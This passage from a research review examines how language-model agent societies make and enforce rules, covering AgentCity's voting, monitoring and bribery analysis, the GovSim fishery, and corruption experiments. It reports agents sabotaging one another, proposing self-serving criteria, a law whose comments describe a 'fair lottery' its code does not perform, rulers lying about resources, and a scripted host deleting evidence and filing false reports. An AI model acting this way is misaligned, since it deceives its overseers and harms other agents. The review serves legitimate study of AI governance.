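3. At least 60% of the agents have to take part in a vote. Each ranks all the options, and the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins.
4. Software rejects the winner if it breaks the budget, requires unavailable abilities, violates the separation of powers or contains inconsistent dependencies.
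5. An official called the Codifier fills in a standard contract template.
6. Software compares the contract with the approved proposal, value by value, and rejects any mismatch.

Agents then bid for the work. Before anyone evaluates the result, the winning bidder must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, which makes later changes to the log detectable. Monitoring software freezes the task if the agent departs too far from its usual behaviour. Further checks follow before the agent gets paid.

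The software check at stage 4 is regimentation, but it covers only those four criteria, so a majority could still write a contract that suits a few of its own members. Another rule limits how concentrated the work can become, but it restrains single agents much more than groups. Three agents that divided all the work equally in an economy of fifteen would score about 714 by Ruan and Zhang's formula, above the required minimum of 600. The system looks for collusion by comparing how agents rank the options, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that agents who coordinate only on important votes may never be caught.

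The separation largely disappears at the top, because the human Override Panel can amend the constitution as well as freeze agents and order sanctions. Ruan and Zhang restrain the panel with rotation, conflict-of-interest rules and deposits that adjudicators can lose. They calculate that bribing enough adjudicators would cost 67–80% of the value of the mission (the agents' project), and conclude that bribery would be irrational.

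That conclusion holds only if the bribers stand to gain less than they pay. For a mission worth 100, a panel of five has deposits of 20 each, so bribing four members costs 80. The recommended panel of seven has deposits of about 14.3 each, so bribing five members costs about 71. A group that could divert the whole 100 would make a profit of 20 with the panel of five and about 29 with the panel of seven.

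The panel might also be under some pressure to raise money. Proceeds from sanctions go to a treasury that funds governance rewards, insurance and transaction costs. Under the default settings, the treasury takes in $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700. Ruan and Zhang expect humans to correct this shortfall by adjusting the settings, but heavier sanctions would also reduce it.

The officials who run the legislative process, including the Codifier, can't vote, legislate or hold deposits. Ruan and Zhang treat these officials as trustworthy and leave the analysis of corrupt ones to future work.

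### What Ruan and Zhang tested

When Ruan and Zhang described AgentCity in April 2026, its main experiments were still running, and they had completed only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. The pilots confirmed that the simulated economy creates a conflict between individual and shared interests, and that results differ measurably between forms of governance. The pilots didn't test whether the full system works, so its protections against collusion and bribery are still an untested design.

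The planned experiment has 200 agents and compares four versions of the economy over 200 rounds:

- one with no rules or contracts;
- one where prompts tell the agents the norms;
- one where the agents legislate and contracts enforce the results;
- the full system, which adds financial incentives and a simulated human panel.

Ruan and Zhang predict that the full system will complete more than 80% of its project milestones and that the version without rules will complete less than 40%. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents will join, including five that submit identical rankings. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that identical rankings are the easiest form of collusion to detect.

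No agent both makes and enforces the rules in any of the four versions. If the full system does best, the cause could be the contracts, the incentives or the panel. Testing whether separating the powers helps would require a fifth version with the same contracts and incentives, in which the enforcers also make the rules.

### Three designs compared

A designer who doesn't want enforcers to rewrite rules freely can give them no rule-changing power, let them adjust a rule within bounds, or let them propose changes that others vote on.

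| Design | How the enforcer can still serve itself | Delay before a needed change |
|---|---|---|
| No rule-changing power | Take bribes, or reinterpret the existing rule | Until the designer notices the problem and acts |
| Bounded adjustment | The same, and choose the most profitable setting within the bounds | None within the bounds, otherwise as above |
| Right to propose, without a vote | The same as with no rule-changing power, and influence which options reach a vote | Until the next vote |

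If enforcers can't change the rules, the system depends on its designer to revise them. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) states that if a system runs long enough, changes in its agents or goals will probably make norm revision essential. After the drought in the pasture, closing the driest corner would raise the herders' total from 12 to 14 a season. If the designer takes four seasons to close it, the herders lose a total of 8. The enforcer sees the problem first but earns nothing by reporting it.

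Bounded adjustment can be much faster, as the traffic software showed. In case (b), any fine above 4 stops overuse, so an enforcer that can set the fine anywhere from 5 to 8 cannot profit from it. Suppose a market then opens for extra animals, and overuse yields 16 instead of 14 before the damage from the other herder. Now only a fine above 6 stops overuse. A loyal enforcer would raise the fine to 7 that day. An enforcer that keeps the fines could choose 5, which would leave each herder with 16 − 5 − 5 = 6 after the damage and the fine, and bring the enforcer 10. The bounds were safe when the designer chose them but are not safe after the market opens, so someone other than the enforcer has to review them when conditions change.

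If both herders must agree to a change, an enforcer that can only propose changes can't get case (d) adopted. But if nobody else can make proposals, it can take most of the benefit of a change the herders need. After the drought, each herder gets 6 under the old rule, and closing the corner would give the first 9 and the second 5. The enforcer can propose to close it, charge the first herder 2.9 and pay the second 1.1. Both then get 6.1, so they have a reason to agree, and the enforcer keeps 1.8 of the gain of 2. If herders can make proposals too, they can agree on a side payment between themselves that leaves the enforcer no share of the gain.

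The delay depends on how often the agents vote. AgentCity's planned experiment holds a legislative session every 20 rounds, so agents would wait about 10 rounds on average to address a problem that appears at a random time, unless a fifth of them petitioned for an earlier session. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* describes a common assumption that only algorithmic governance can keep up with AI agents. Software agents can vote quickly, but AgentCity still relies on people to change its more fundamental rules.

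For emergencies, the designer can let an enforcer suspend an activity while others decide what to do, much as AgentCity's monitoring software freezes a suspicious task. An enforcer could also abuse this power. A herder that earns 10 on the pasture and could earn 3 elsewhere would pay up to 7 to avoid a season's suspension, the same amount the enforcer charged for moderate use in case (d). Suspensions therefore have to be short, and the enforcer shouldn't be able to renew them by itself.

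## Experiments with language-model agents that write their own rules

Unlike the herders in the pasture, language-model agents may not always work out their payoffs and act on them. They can write rules as well as follow them, so researchers have begun to let them change their own rules and to record what the agents do.

The most detailed of these experiments is GovSim-SelfGovern, the fishery where five agents vote on laws written as short programs. Gregory Rehm describes it in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*

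### A fishery with its own laws

Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. If it catches less, it draws on its savings, and if those don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. A lake with a capacity of 100 can therefore supply 50 units every round, well above the 35 that five agents need.

Rehm also ran two harder games, in which the capacity falls during the first few rounds. In one it settles at 65, and all five agents can last the full 12 rounds only if they save some of the early surplus. In the other it settles at 56, which supplies 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents.

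Each round goes as follows:

1. The agents choose how much to catch.
2. They discuss possible rules, and each may propose one law.
3. A software checker runs each law on a copy of the fishery. If it finds an error, the author has two chances to fix it.
4. The agents see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, then vote. A majority passes it.
5. The law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

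A law can limit catches, set how much of an excess catch an agent forfeits, move resources between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the fishery. It can't create resources or overdraw the treasury. It also can't set a catch limit so low that an agent would starve, although it can expel that agent. The checker tests whether a law is possible, and the voters decide whether it is fair.

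The agents can't change the checker or the majority rule. In Ostrom's terms, they control only the operational level, and the experimenter keeps the two levels above it.

The checker also tests a law only against the present state of the fishery. One law added money to poor agents' accounts without taking it from the treasury. It passed because no agent was poor enough to qualify then. Whenever an agent did qualify, the checker would cancel the payment because it created resources out of nothing.

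### Whether the groups survived

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. All five agents in a group ran the same model. Rehm ran each version five times with each model, so each cell in this table covers 40 runs.

| Game | Nobody starved, no laws | Nobody starved, laws by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75% |
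| Barely enough for five | 5% | 5% |
| Enough for four | 0% | 2.5% |

Expelled agents don't count as starved, so a group can succeed on this measure by removing members.

Laws helped only when fish were plentiful, and the evidence for even that is weak. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3.5% of the time, but that figure rises to 21% after correcting for the six tests run.

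Two changes helped much more in the hardest game, each raising the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. One gave the agents a treasury of 100 units at the start, and the other let the models reason at length before they acted. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members by sharing out the reserve, whereas all eleven that succeeded with extended reasoning removed at least one member.

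### Which laws passed

Across the three games, the agents passed 531 of the 2,171 valid proposals they made under majority voting without extended reasoning or a starting treasury.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

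In the hardest game, 118 proposals listed on the ballot the agents they would remove, and two passed. Agents marked for removal voted for these proposals 6% of the time. Support was also low among agents who would have stayed, at 18%. Of the 118 proposals, 91 would have removed at least two agents.

The group's power to block changes therefore protected individual members, but at a large loss to the group. The same thing happened in the pasture after the drought, when one herder could block a change that would have raised the total. A side payment solved that problem. The starting treasury played a similar role in the fishery. It gave the agents something to share, and they almost stopped proposing removals.

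The agents' votes were more self-serving than their proposals. About 98% of removal laws named no agent in their code and instead set a general test, such as how long an agent had been in the game. The checker then showed which agents the law would remove. In the runs without extended reasoning, agents in the hardest game voted for their own removal laws 66% of the time when the ballot named only other agents, but 19% of the time when it named the law's author. Many had evidently written a law without realizing that it would remove them.

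An agent that knows how a rule will affect it can write the rule in its own favour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model were told to translate the same program into three different languages. The copies sabotaged one another, and some groups ended the conflict by agreeing to a contest whose losers would step down. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, one agent proposed criteria that favoured its own work and later called them "self-serving but genuinely principled". An enforcer that keeps the fines is in the same position, because it knows who will profit from a rule before writing it.

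One group in the hardest game did vote to remove four of its five members. A Sonnet 4.5 agent, itself one of the four, proposed the law, which passed by three votes to two with three of the victims in favour. The remaining agent survived to the end. The notes in the law's code described a "fair lottery", but the code ranked agents by their time in the game and made no random draw. Voters who rely on an author's description of a rule can therefore approve something different from what the rule does.

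### What the ballot showed the voters

The table suggests that agents accept a removal more readily if it would happen later. To test this, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and put different versions of it to the models in 2,382 separate votes. The law limited catches when the stock fell below a threshold and expelled any agent that couldn't meet its needs. When the stock was already below the threshold, the ballot named the agent that would be expelled, and 8% of votes were in favour. When the stock was still above the threshold, the ballot listed no immediate effects, and approval rose to 55%.

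The voters noticed the removal. Two thirds of those who saw the delayed version mentioned it in their reasons. Showing voters the full code instead of a summary lowered approval of both versions but left a wide gap between them (4% versus 35%).

A second round of votes separated the effect of delaying a removal from the effect of naming the agent to be removed. When the ballot for a delayed removal named that agent, approval fell from 54% to 15% if the voter was the one named, but only from 56% to 51% if it was another agent. So the agents tended to protect their own membership once they knew it was at risk, but did little to protect anyone else's.

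Some of the extra support for delayed removals is reasonable, because these removals may never happen. Across all the fishery runs, groups lost a member by removal after 28 of the 31 removal laws that named a victim, but after only 24 of the 66 delayed laws.

An enforcer could still exploit the difference by proposing a charge that starts only when the pasture becomes crowded. Herders who would vote down the same charge if it started today might not block this one. A designer who gives ordinary agents blocking power should therefore have the checker run each proposal under several likely future conditions and show every voter what that voter would lose in each.

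Procedure also mattered to the voters. In a related set of votes on removing another agent, some ballots carried a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. None of these existed in the case being voted on. The note lowered approval for removal by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a note that the removed agent would not survive.

### A dictator in the fishery

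In another version of the hardest game, one agent, the "dictator", could enact any law that passed the checker, and nobody could vote it down. The dictator could expel everyone else, but the checker rejected any law that would remove the dictator.

Nobody starved in 15% of the runs under a dictator, compared with 2.5% under majority voting, though the difference could be due to chance. Four of the six successes came from the five runs with Qwen 3.5 122B and two from Sonnet 4.5, while the other six models had none. But the Qwen groups finished with an average of only 1.8 of their five members.

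Without a vote, every proposed removal passed, so the low success rate shows that voters weren't the only obstacle. Rehm points out that dictators enacted slightly fewer laws per run than majorities, 3.27 against 3.73, which makes it hard to separate the effect of concentrated power from that of less legislation. Measured inequality across the whole group rose slightly, within the margin of error. The results don't include the dictators' own catches, so it's unclear from them whether dictators wrote laws to enrich themselves.

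### Rules from inside and outside the group

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents made themselves with rules from an outside source, which the agents in the fishery did not have. Six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, played three games. In the first they gathered resources on a grid, where they could also attack and steal. In the second they divided tokens between themselves and a common pool, and in the third they traded goods. Every ten turns an overseer eliminated the agent with the lowest contribution, wealth or progress.

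Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. The rest received a fixed constitution from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote candidate constitutions, tested them in simulated games and kept the ones that scored best.

The score combined three quantities between 0 and 1:

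Stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict

Each figure below is the average of ten runs.

| Game | No constitution | Amended by the agents | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Common pool | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The search did clearly better than the agents in the first two games, and nothing made a clear difference to trading. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no rule is generally best for bargaining over private information.

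Niranjani and colleagues explain the gap in the other games largely through punishment. Under the constitution that the search produced for the common pool, agents were to contribute all ten tokens every round and spend one token punishing a player who had contributed less. None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules asked members to punish one another at their own expense. The researchers conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its members.

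Their own records point to a different explanation. Of the 30 groups, 29 adopted penalties, such as a 5% cut in an agent's share of resources, but the games had no official or software to apply them. The search also had better information. Its instructions listed every action in the game and the formula for the score, and neither appears in the wording of the request for amendments. The search also optimised the same score that the comparison used.

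It is also unclear whether the punishment rule was responsible for the results, because no agent in any run of the common-pool game spent tokens on punishment. The threat may have been enough, as Brafman and Tennenholtz expected it to be with the punishers in their warehouse, or the agents may have just obeyed the instruction to contribute ten tokens. Testing a constitution with that instruction but no punishment rule would help distinguish between these explanations.

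The constitution found by the search no longer scored highest when the game changed. It was made for a pool that multiplied contributions by 1.5. With a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution destroys value, so the group does best if everyone keeps their tokens. The fixed constitution still required agents to contribute all ten. Groups using it scored 0.48, compared with 0.51 for groups with no constitution and 0.54 for groups that amended their own.

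That productivity score understates the damage because it compares output with what full contribution would yield at the current multiplier, so an obedient group scores the same at any multiplier. Each agent's income from the pool fell from 15 tokens a round to 7.5, less than the 10 it could have kept.

The fixed 15 km/h speed limit had the same weakness. Niranjani and colleagues propose starting with a constitution from the search and letting agents amend it, but they haven't tested this. An enforcer that can amend rules could drop a harmful one or keep one it profits from enforcing, but nobody in these games earned anything from enforcement.

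### Experiments with unequal power

Several other experiments give one agent more power than the rest, though not the power to write rules. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents draw on a pool of $120. After each harvest, the remaining money doubles, up to a maximum of $120. In the equal version, each agent may take up to $30 a round. A "boss" may also take up to $30 but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything left. In a fourth version, the king tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

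Across the six models in the main results, an average of 90% of runs lasted all 12 rounds with equal agents, 47% with a boss, 23% with a king, and 13% with a king who could lie. The boss could take no more than anyone else, so the advantage of moving last was enough to do a lot of harm. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, much as Olson would expect of a ruler about to lose power.

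Leaders with less power had better results. According to *PAVE* (2026), groups of agents sharing a fishery lasted longer and were better off with elected leaders than without them. Rehm notes that these leaders could only steer the agenda and the discussion, while each agent still chose its own catch.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave agents roles such as treasury and parliament under three templates of government. GPT-5 mini agents broke rules or abused their authority at least once in 30% of runs under the template with distributed authority and collective oversight, and in 75% and 87.5% of runs under the other two. Severe corruption was rarer, at 10%, 17% and 50% of runs in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did best under the first template, but the order of the other two was reversed. A small Qwen model failed in every run under all three.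 The templates differ in oversight, executive power and economic organisation, so the results can't show which of these matters.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) comes closest to studying a self-interested enforcer. It rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where agents can work, vote, steal and fight, and divided the town's ten agents among three organisations. One organisation ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every complaint. In one version, this organisation was honest and no crimes occurred. In the other, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the others.

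Over five runs, one of the cheating host's agents committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports. It didn't need to change any rules, because it controlled the evidence. When every organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record, the same tricks led to no crimes and no false convictions. This supports the condition that two wardens who police each other need a record that neither controls. However, the researchers scripted the cheating, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would cheat. Two of the researchers had also designed the protocol they were testing.

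The victims offered little resistance. Agents of the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, but none succeeded. Nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents. In the original town, described in *Emergence World* (2026), removing an agent takes a 70% vote. If the rebuilt town kept that threshold, the six outsiders would have needed one vote from the host's agents. They might well have got it, since 39 of the 71 crimes were against the host organisation's own members.

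### Short runs, shared models and prompted motives

Most of these groups had four to ten agents and played for a dozen rounds, 40 to 80 turns, or two simulated days. That leaves little time for a reputation to form, or for an official to change the rules through many small steps.

The agents in a group also usually ran the same model, so their votes were less independent than they look. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents working on the same project gave a piece of it the same name. In one set of Rehm's votes, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time they saw the same ballot. Five copies of a model may therefore all miss the same flaw in a proposal, so requiring more of them to agree protects the group less than Buchanan and Tullock's calculation implies.

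The prompt can affect an agent's behavior more than the model does. In the hardest version of the fishery, agents accepted their own removal in 91% of votes after a note about duty to the community, and in 2.5% after a note about self-interest. In the simulated town, one agent had a profile with instructions to create conflict. In a study with working sanctions, that agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions imposed and kept offending, usually again within an hour of simulated time.

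Results from people may not carry over to language-model agents. The groups of people studied at Brown University never voted to allow punishment of high contributors. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models that could punish one another chose the wrong targets, and cooperation didn't improve. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. According to *PAVE*, models trained to reason picked the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated.

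### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a system where only enforcers can change the rules with one where ordinary agents can block their changes. The dictator in the fishery could make laws alone, but software enforced them. The cheating host enforced the rules but couldn't change them, and AgentCity's planned experiment separates rule-making from enforcement in every version.

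Researchers could run the missing test in the fishery with a few changes. One agent would decide which catches count as excessive and keep what violators forfeit. In the first version the definition of excessive would be fixed, in the second the enforcer could change it alone, and in the third a change would need the consent of the other four agents. Researchers would have to record the enforcer's income separately from everyone else's, since total output can stay the same while the enforcer takes most of it. They would also need to run each version with and without an instruction to maximise that income, so that they could tell whether an enforcer was exploiting its power or just following its prompt.
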